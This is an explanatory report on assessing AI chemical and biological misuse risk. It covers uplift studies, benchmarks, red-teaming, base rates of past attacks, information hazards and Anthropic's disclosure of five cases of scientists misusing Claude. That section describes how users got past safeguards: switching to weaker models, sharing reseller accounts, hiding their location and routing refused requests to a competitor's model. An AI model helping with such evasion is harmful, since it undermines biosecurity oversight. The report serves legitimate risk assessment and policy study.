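# Assessing Chemical and Biological Misuse Risk from AI Models: Scarce Data and the Question of What to Publish

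## What an assessment of chemical and biological misuse tries to measure

Scientists use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise scientific literature, suggest experiments and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The same help could serve someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Since about 2023, AI developers, governments and independent researchers have been trying to estimate how much difference it would make. Developers usually run their tests before releasing a model. Several have committed to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they will add safeguards or reconsider the release.

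Assessors want to know how much access to a model would change the chance that someone causes mass harm. They cannot measure this directly, because past attacks are few and no ethical experiment could let volunteers attempt one. They instead measure narrower things, such as whether the model answers hard virology questions or whether students do better laboratory work with its help, and reason from the results to the larger question.

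### From capability to risk

A capability evaluation tests what a model, or a person using it, can do. A risk assessment estimates how likely harm is and how large it would be. "This model outperforms virologists" describes a test score, though it is easily mistaken for a statement about danger. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place the main gap in the evidence at the step from a demonstrated capability to an estimate of risk.

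The step is hard because of what lies between a capable model and a casualty. The pathway to harm is the sequence from intent through planning, acquisition, production and use to casualties, and every part of it must succeed. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a pathway has four stages, and a person with only the internet has a 20% chance of getting through the first, 50% for the second, 50% for the third and 2% for the fourth. If the stages are independent, the chances multiply:

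0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If a model raised this person's chance of completing the first stage from 20% to 80%, a test of that stage alone would show a large improvement. The chance of completing the whole pathway would also rise fourfold, but only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Even perfect help with the first stage could not raise it above 0.5%, which is the person's chance of completing the other three stages. If the person had no chance of completing the fourth stage, help with the first would not change the overall chance.

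Suppose a second model raises the chance of success at every stage by half, to 30%, 75%, 75% and 3%. No single test result would cause much alarm, yet the chance of completing all four stages rises to about 0.5%, slightly more than with the first model. A result from one stage can therefore overstate or understate the overall risk.

Real stages are not independent, since someone skilled enough for one is more likely to manage the next. Risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm a successful attempt would cause, neither of which a capability evaluation measures.

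### Uplift as a comparison

Most studies in this field set out to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available tools, usually the internet. A correct and detailed answer provides no uplift if the user would have found it in ten minutes of searching, while patchier answers might help a lot if the user would otherwise have given up.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two documents that both report it may have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, documents several uses. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks.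 OpenAI seldom uses it, and has applied it to the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human user.

Even with a shared definition, the number depends on choices that the investigators make in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that a study must specify its users, the information they have without the model, the kind of attack it covers, its scoring and the rule for calling an effect material. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

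An assessment first has to specify which users it is concerned with. According to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Meta's framework, applied in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), has two separate outcomes of concern: medium-impact chemical and biological weapons reaching people of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons reaching people of high skill. A model might help one of these groups and barely help the other. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices, people with little training in the relevant science. Each study sets its own limit on how much training a novice can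 have.

The baseline matters as much, because a new model may look like a large advance over a search engine but a small one over last year's models, which anyone can already use. Assessors use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds to that from existing tools and models. The AI company Reflection took this approach in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where the wide availability of comparable models counted towards a rating of "Limited" for biological weapons. The comparison is a fair guide to what one release changes, but if each developer compares its model only with those already out, a long run of releases that each add little risk can add a lot in total.

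Assessments also differ in which part of the pathway they test. Measuring how much a model helps someone write a plan does not show how much it helps them carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out as large, especially for people without relevant expertise. It reserves the term "real uplift" for gains in the laboratory, as distinct from gains in knowledge.

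### The kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, sorts biological safety evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Controlled studies can be done on paper or in a laboratory, and developers can also look at how people actually use their models. That gives five kinds of evidence, in rough order of realism and cost.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that assessors use to score models. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, repeatable and good for comparing models. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. But a benchmark tests a model without a human user, so it cannot show uplift. Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*,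 Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks, which theory links to real-world risk.

Expert probing, or red-teaming, replaces the fixed list of questions with a specialist who questions the model, follows up on its answers and tries to get past its safeguards. A good red-teamer finds things that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. The exercise shows that a model can do something under skilled questioning. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is a weak basis for estimating how much non-experts as a group would gain, since there is usually no comparison group.

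Some studies have participants write attack plans, some with a model and others, for comparison, with only the internet. Experts then score the plans. In a randomized controlled trial, investigators assign participants to the two groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in scores to the model. Because the plans are never carried out, an expert's score for "likelihood of success" is a forecast that nobody can check against an outcome.

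Laboratory trials come closer to measuring what people can do, because participants handle physical materials in a wet lab and either complete a procedure or fail. These trials also test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Investigators use harmless stand-in tasks for legal and ethical reasons, so the conclusion still depends on an argument that success would carry over to the real task. Such trials are slow and expensive. A partial list compiled by the Frontier Model Forum includes 18 public evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 12 used benchmarks and only six included a controlled study of any kind, on paper or in the lab.

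Observed use is the most realistic evidence because the users and their intentions are real. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could, according to the company, have supported weapons development. But usage records have no control group, so they show what someone asked but not what that person would have managed without the model. This evidence is also limited to the cases developers detect.

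Cost also causes delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, one of whom observed that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. More realistic studies are more likely to describe models that people have stopped using. Participants took this as a warning that impressive outputs may not translate into real-world capability, and that current bottlenecks may not last.

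### The state of the evidence in 2026

Developers' own statements need careful reading. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" and described this as a precaution, given the lack of definitive evidence. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk under the company's own framework. Anthropic explained that, as Claude's scores improved, it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic science and engineering backgrounds who tried to develop such weapons.

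Saying that harm cannot be ruled out is a weaker claim than saying that it happens. Under this standard, a developer adds safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is harmless, without waiting for evidence of harm. That is a defensible rule for a rare and severe event. However, the activation of safeguards shows only that a company's tests could not sufficiently reassure it, and does not measure the size of the risk.

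The direct evidence on uplift was mixed when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it. In one study they cite, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. Those earlier findings deserve less weight than they often receive. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, RAND's trial of attack planning involved 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

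Bengio and colleagues identify other gaps. Comprehensive studies are rare. Most evaluations test a single model or tool, whereas a real user could combine several, and it is unclear whether the published results overstate or understate the risk. Governments classify much of the relevant data, particularly on states' use of AI. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

The imbalance between chemistry and biology comes partly from how the two kinds of agent cause harm. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm it can do depends on the amount present and how many people it reaches, and an assessor can set at least a rough upper limit. Some biological agents multiply and pass from person to person, so casualties can extend far beyond the people first exposed, and a very unlikely outcome can account for most of the estimated expected harm. Anthropic says it made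 biological weapons a major initial focus of its tests because of the potential consequences.

Other developers also give more attention to biology than to chemistry. The "Chemical & Biological" chapter of Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concentrates on biological agents. Reflection tested Beam's chemical capabilities with a public multiple-choice benchmark, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* states that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate operational capability. Chemistry does have an official forum in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. A working group of its scientific advisers produced the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But assessors cannot fill the gap in chemistry with results from biology. Gupta and colleagues tested one model in the chemical, biological, radiological and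 nuclear domains, found that its effects differed among them, and concluded that each domain needs its own evaluation.

### The problem of publishing results

Bengio and colleagues also note that developers report their results in varying detail, or withhold them as too sensitive. Outsiders cannot check unpublished results, but publishing them in detail may help an attacker.

The usual vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is a narrower case in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, and publicity about the most worrying ones shortens the search. A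 careful study of where AI helps most could create both hazards. It might contain sensitive technical detail, and even without that detail it would show where to look.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. When a developer withholds its tests, the public has to trust its judgement of its own product, and other researchers cannot find its mistakes or build on its methods. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to conceal an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

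Assessors can use their judgement to choose a course between full publication and silence. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend anticipating the hazard before the scientific work begins, weighing how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting favoured two channels, with general findings for the public and protected routes for sensitive details. Giving sensitive material only to vetted people is called managed access. Someone must still decide which details are sensitive, and at present that is often the developer whose model is being tested.

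## The record of past chemical and biological attacks

Assessors estimating how likely an attack is usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For chemical and biological attacks, the base rate comes from a handful of databases of past plots. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses such counts as one input to a model of the yearly risk from a lone attacker, and Gupta and colleagues drew on real types of attacker for the scenarios in their planning study. The counts are less precise than they look because they depend on what the compilers treat as an attempt and which attempts they hear about.

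### What counts as an attempt

The main public source is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, compiled by START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. Its "non-state actors" are anyone acting independently of a government, from a single person to an insurgent army. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, earlier datasets covered too little or recorded too few details, and most gave unreliable sources the same weight as reliable ones. START's researchers therefore built their own, called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN). The current database is the updated online version of POICN.

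START's staff code each case from public material such as news reports, without using classified files or interviewing the investigators. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* gives the public a limited set of variables, and researchers can request the rest.

The POICN database includes events in which no one obtained a weapon. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) sorts the events into three levels. "Plot/pursuit" covers everything from a group discussing whether to seek a weapon to a failed attempt to acquire one. "Possession" means that someone acquired an agent but did not use it, and "attack" means any use. A single conversation can therefore count as one event, and so can a project lasting years.

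The database covers ideological cases and leaves out purely criminal ones, such as revenge poisonings. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, notes that four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 are excluded because they were plainly criminal. START has begun a separate database for criminal cases, with 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023.

Righetti, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, took his counts from the 2024 version of the main database. He describes them as attempts to obtain a weapon and successes in doing so. Binder's January 2025 report on the same database instead separates attacks and attempted attacks from all other events.

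| Cases | Righetti: successes out of attempts | Binder: attacks out of events |
|---|---|---|
| All chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 263 of 581 (45%) | 284 of 593 (48%) |
| Biological only | 26 of 130 (20%) | 28 of about 132 (21%) |
| Individuals only | 21 of 82 (26%) | not given |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 (21%) | not given |

The two sets of figures are so close that Righetti's "successes" may really be attacks, though neither author says so. If so, someone who acquired an agent and never used it would count as a failure, and the figures would understate how often people who seek a weapon get one. The American cases in POICN give an idea of the size of this effect. Of 88 events up to 2013, 47 (53%) were attacks and another six were possession without an attack, so someone obtained an agent in 60% of them.

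Righetti also gives a much smaller number, 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. In an appendix to his report, he starts from 48 instances and removes those that the database labels as toxins. About three quarters of the recorded individuals who sought a biological weapon were therefore after a toxin. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and like chemical agents they cannot start an epidemic. The published counts do not divide the ten successes between toxins and other agents, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the 13 from them.

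According to Righetti's summary, Carus's 2001 study of the twentieth century found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them. That is an acquisition rate of 57%, compared with 20% in START's data. Righetti treats the higher figure as an overestimate, but Carus may have used a stricter definition of a case. Excluding idle talk would remove failures from the count and raise the rate.

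### How much the small numbers can support

Even a perfect count of 48 cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. The observed success rate for individuals seeking biological agents is 10/48, or 21%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. One standard formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

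Here p is the observed rate (10/48), n is the number of cases (48) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is a range from about 12% to 34%. Ten successes in 48 cases would be unremarkable whether the true rate were one in eight or one in three.

The same calculation gives a range of 14% to 28% for START's 26 of 130, and 33% to 79% for Carus's eight of 14. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sources. The sources almost certainly differ in what they count or the periods they cover.

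Righetti notes that no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, which would be the worst outcome. But 30 years without such an event is too short a period to show that the risk is close to zero. If the chance of an event is the same every year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is (1 − yearly chance)³⁰. With a yearly chance of 10%, that is about 4%. The 95% upper bound is the yearly chance at which 30 years without an event would have a probability of 5%, and it is just under 10%. By the usual standard of evidence, three decades without an event therefore rule out only an event that happens about once a decade or more often.

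Thirty years without an attack that could kill millions is weak evidence about whether the yearly chance of one is 1% or 0.1%. The probability of seeing no such attack in that time would be 74% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one. With so many lives at stake, that tenfold difference in risk matters a great deal. Lowering the upper bound on the yearly chance to 1% would take about 300 years without such an attack. Anyone who puts the yearly risk at 1% or 0.1% is therefore relying on other evidence, such as a judgement about how hard such an attack would be to carry out.

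### What goes unrecorded

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for missing cases. Successful attacks usually make the news, but plots that police stop quietly may not, and plots that someone drops early probably leave no trace. Righetti points out that American state and local authorities have no general duty to report the ideologically motivated crimes they prevent, and that police may prefer to keep some cases quiet. Only three events in the database count as "proto-plots", which he thinks is too few.

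START's own counts fit this suspicion. Ackerman and colleagues listed 88 American events up to 2013, of which 47 were attacks. Binder lists 125 up to 2024, of which 49 were attacks. The total grew by 37 and the number of attacks by only two, so the share of events that were attacks fell from 53% to 39%. Some of the additions are new plots, but START's researchers also went back as far as 2000 looking for cases they had missed. Other additions may therefore be old plots, and the apparent success rate depends partly on how hard researchers have looked for failures.

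The record also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21% of events in the main database and 62% in the criminal one. Binder thinks the more likely reason is that American courts are open and reporters can follow cases through them, and doubts that Americans are so much more prone to these crimes. By contrast, 22 of the 24 events from China come from 1998, when the government attributed them all to one group.

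Ricin, a toxin, shows how large the undercount could be. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. They were guessing, and they had in mind everyone who intends to use ricin, including people who never get as far as an incident. Still, START's criminal database suggests that Righetti's list is too short. By Binder's percentages, the database contains about 20 ricin cases worldwide, most from a single decade. If the American share of those matches the American share of the whole database, about a dozen took place in the United States, which is more than Righetti's eight for the century so far but far short of ten a year.

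Counting unrecorded failures would lower the estimated success rate without changing the past danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that 480 individuals had sought biological weapons, ten times the recorded number, and that all the unrecorded ones failed. The success rate would fall from 21% to 2%, but the number of successes would still be ten.

An undercount of failures makes little difference to estimates of future danger if AI mostly helps people who were already likely to succeed, but a large difference if it helps everyone who tries. If an AI model doubled everyone's chance of success, it would add ten successes whether the pool held 48 people or 480. If it instead raised everyone's chance by ten percentage points, it would add about five successes in the smaller pool and 48 in the larger one.

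### Attacks come in waves

Using a base rate also means assuming that the future will resemble the past, which isn't safe with a record this uneven. Binder finds three surges in attacks, apart from the Chinese reports of 1998. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was behind the surge in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq was behind the one in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, was behind the one from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia.

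Because the cases are clustered, very few years resemble the average. The formulas above also treat each case as independent, but 20 plots by one organisation, with the same leaders and skills, provide much less information than 20 plots by unrelated perpetrators. The interval of 12% to 34% is therefore probably too narrow.

Ideologically motivated events of all kinds have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Part of the recent drop may be due to delayed reporting, since cases often become public years later. The rest may be real, but a decline that follows the collapse of particular organisations is weak evidence about future attackers.

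Chemical weapons feature in 83.5% of the attacks and attempted attacks in the data, and biological agents in 9.9%. Across all types of weapon, START counts 546 known deaths and at least 5,845 injuries in 35 years, or about 16 deaths a year. Since 2011, biological attacks and attempted attacks have used only toxins. The cases most relevant to fears of an epidemic are therefore the fewest and the oldest, and biology has changed considerably since then. Righetti notes that many of the case studies behind claims about tacit knowledge come from the 1980s and 1990s.

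### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

With so few cases, two of them carry much of the argument, and people on both sides cite them.

Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its members tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to a chemical weapon, which they released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Those who think the danger is modest argue that if a rich and determined organisation could not make biological weapons, an amateur working alone would have little chance. Others take the case as proof that some people want to kill on a huge scale, and attribute the cult's failure to the limited knowledge available to its members at the time. Some of the sources and experts Righetti consulted suggested that the group might have pursued viruses if it had had access to modern biology.

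In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to targets in the United States, killing five people. The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax, but he died before the case could come to trial. If the FBI was right, a specialist with years of training carried out the attack alone, which suggests that expertise is a serious barrier. Money and manpower don't explain why he would have been more capable than Aum's members. If the main reason was expertise, a technology that spreads expertise deserves attention.

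The cases also differ in motive. Aum's leaders hoped for an apocalypse and wanted to kill very large numbers of people, but the group had too little skill. The sender of the letters was skilled, but the suspected motive was the much narrower one of winning support for a vaccine research programme, which does not require mass death. The public record contains no confirmed case of a person with both the wish and the skill to cause an epidemic. That may be because the combination is very rare, or because people with the wish have so far been unable to acquire the skill.

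### Few who want to, or few who can

The first argument for finding the rarity of chemical and biological attacks reassuring is that most terrorists have little reason to attempt them. Most want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily with other weapons. An infectious disease would also kill their own supporters. Many are wary of untried methods, and al-Qaeda's leaders at first hesitated over the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity. The COVID-19 pandemic showed what a virus can do, but it does not seem to have increased interest in biological weapons within al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

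The other half of the case is that such attacks are difficult. Binder concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. His evidence has gaps, since START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 perpetrators in its companion database. But nothing in the public record suggests many near misses.

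Intent and difficulty are hard to separate. People seldom spend a year on something they expect to fail at, so a shortage of attempts may itself be a result of the difficulty. Righetti compares a project that would take a year and have a 1% chance of success with one that would take three months and have a 20% chance. More people would presumably try the second. If so, a technology that made the task easier would raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, and a base rate from before the technology would underestimate both.

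START knows of 32 plots to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the plotters themselves abandoned. In 12 of them, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered an unconventional weapon first, though this has not been demonstrated. This offers a little evidence that some intent to use unconventional weapons goes unnoticed because the attackers choose a more familiar method. It does not show that these people would have wanted to cause an epidemic, a far more extreme aim than most of them had.

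Some evidence about intent does not depend on how difficult an attack is. Many thousands of people already have advanced training in biology, and almost none have used it for mass violence. This is probably the best reason to think that very few people want to cause an epidemic. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who finish a doctorate and hold a laboratory job are not a random sample of the population. Their training may also restrain them through habits and supervision that someone who got the same help from a chatbot would not have.

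The record is therefore better evidence that the risk was low under past conditions than of how the risk would change if attacks became easier. More years of the same public data would improve the evidence on that second question slowly. Righetti suggests that government agencies are better placed to improve it, since they may hold private information about people who tried and were stopped.

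## Five cases Anthropic found in its own usage records

AI developers also hold private information about people who might be pursuing weapons, because they can see how customers use their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published some of this information in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda. The report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had before publicly shared such evidence about its own platform.

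### The five cases

In one case, someone asked for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus, which means altering its genes to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

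Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and editing. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical.

Anthropic also found an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. Anthropic's safeguards did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

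The other two projects involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new versions, and said the goal was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep parts of the progress reports vague.

### How Anthropic found and handled them

Only one of the five cases, the application linked to the military institute, comes with a clear explanation of how Anthropic found it. Anthropic's biological safety classifier, an automated filter that checks conversations for dangerous content, blocked the request. Staff then investigated further because of the combination of subject and institute. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team responsible, lists its usual sources of leads as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

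Anthropic banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. In the military-linked case, it also alerted government authorities and the other AI companies affected. A ban does not always end a project, however. The platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

The bans are also weak evidence about what the researchers wanted. Anthropic says it banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, a rule that would apply to anyone there, whatever they were using Claude for.

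Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It said it was withholding their institutions and countries, along with the specific agents and techniques, because identifying working scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger. It did not apply this rule consistently, since its case descriptions name several of the viruses.

### What real users add to the evidence

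Uplift experiments give volunteers harmless stand-in tasks, but the people in these five cases were working on their own projects. At least some had laboratories and state funding.

They were also working scientists, which bears on the debate over whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. The cases show that experts with access to well-equipped facilities want this help enough to break a company's rules to get it. They do not show that novices are uninterested, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, and a beginner who openly asks for a weapon and is refused may be neither.

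Several of these projects had state backing, so START's database of non-state attackers would exclude them even if one had led to a weapon. Usage records can capture a project while it is still a grant application, long before any attack or arrest. They also show which tasks scientists give a model, so assessors could check whether their tests resemble those tasks.

The cases have no control group, so they are much less useful for measuring uplift. Anthropic based its judgement that the help was mainly clerical on reading the conversations. The researcher who wrote a grant application in an hour might have written an equally good one alone in a few weeks, so the help may only have saved time.

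One argument for relying on monitoring is that misuse would take a long time, giving a developer many chances to notice it. According to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon with an AI system's help would take weeks or months of repeated questions. Monitoring helps less if a user spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

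### What the records miss

Anthropic can count only the cases it notices. Its classifier let the two toxin projects proceed largely without interruption. The company says this was by design, because the classifier was built to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds that might become medicines. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Stronger safeguards may have kept such users away from those models, or the company may have missed cases there.

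Anthropic also cannot see what its users do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that an operation may use different models for different steps. In the military-linked case, for example, the platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where there may be no company monitoring their use. A fall in the number of cases on Claude could therefore mean that the same people had moved to other models.

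The records also cover only conversations. Anthropic inferred from the labels on some data that the group studying the animal virus probably had physical samples, and from later drafts that the military-linked research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Both inferences are reasonable, but neither shows what happened in the laboratory.

### Inferring intent

Even a complete transcript would often leave the purpose of the work unclear. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help scientists recognise a natural threat early or design a vaccine, but it can also help someone make the virus more dangerous on purpose.

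Anthropic argues that a user who openly says they want to do harm is probably not very sophisticated, and that a capable one would present the work as ordinary science. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

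This is a sound warning against trusting appearances, but if a hidden weapons programme looks like ordinary science, investigators cannot use appearance to tell the two apart. They need signs that are more common in weapons work than in legitimate work.

Hiding one's location is a poor sign of this kind, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude, whatever the project. Gounder quotes a biosecurity expert, who asked not to be named, as saying the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

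Asking for vague progress reports is more unusual. An invented example shows how far such a sign could shift a judgement. Suppose that one in 100 projects of this general kind serves a weapons programme, that 60% of those projects use deliberately vague reports, and that 10% of legitimate projects do so too, perhaps to protect a patent. The chance that a project with vague reports serves a weapons programme is then:

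(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.057, or about 6%.

The sign raises the probability almost sixfold, which would justify a closer look, but about 94% of the projects that show it would still be legitimate. This result depends heavily on the assumed starting figure of one in 100, and nobody outside the programmes concerned knows the real figure.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that he would want to see a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Most of that evidence would not appear in a chat record, and outsiders cannot look for it because Anthropic withheld the names.

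### Why five cases do not give a rate

Calculating a rate of misuse would require knowing how many people used Claude to pursue a biological weapon, and the five cases don't establish that number. It could be zero, since Anthropic has not established that any of the cases was a weapons effort, or it could be far more than five, since the company may have missed some. It is also unclear what to count, because one "case" was a single researcher and another involved a platform with dozens of users.

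The denominator depends on the question. Dividing by all Claude users would give the chance that a typical user is pursuing a weapon. Dividing by the number of biologists who use Claude would give the chance for a member of that much smaller group. To learn how often people who want such a weapon turn to Claude, an assessor would need to know how many such people exist, which is much of what the assessor is trying to find out.

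Some invented figures show how much these choices matter. Suppose all five cases were real weapons efforts. If Anthropic catches half of such efforts, there were ten, and if it catches one in 100, there were 500. The same five cases could then mean a rate of one in five million (ten among 50 million users) or one in 100 (500 among 50,000 biologists), which is 50,000 times as high.

Anthropic did publish one figure that looks more like a denominator. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for both good and harmful uses, but Anthropic did not say how many. Even an exact number would only give the share of projects that could be misused, not the share that anyone meant to misuse.

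A rise in reported cases next year would be as hard to interpret as the growth in START's counts, since it could come from more misuse or from better detection.

### How experts and journalists read the report

Two former US officials who saw the report before its release found it alarming. Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, describing the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

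Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military-linked research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning. Some news coverage left out that uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons.

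Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He noted that the pathogens all occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military connection is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. He accepted that scientists could be getting around access controls to keep their work secret, but they could equally be doing so to use the best tools available.

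Koblentz has the stronger case on what the five examples prove. But Weber's main recommendation, that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools capable of this level of biological work, does not depend on who is right. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion because its classifier could not tell good purposes from bad in highly technical research. Verifying users would let a developer consider who they are and where they work, as well as what they type.

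Others focused on the lack of rules. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. No US policy requires developers to test their models for biological risks of national importance. Gounder added that no US law required Anthropic to build its classifier or publish its findings. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the oversight of high-risk research as a patchwork of laws and agencies, and reports growing calls for the government to review new models. Such reviews could cover American developers, but tighter American rules on laboratory research would have little effect on laboratories abroad.

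### Disclosures about other developers

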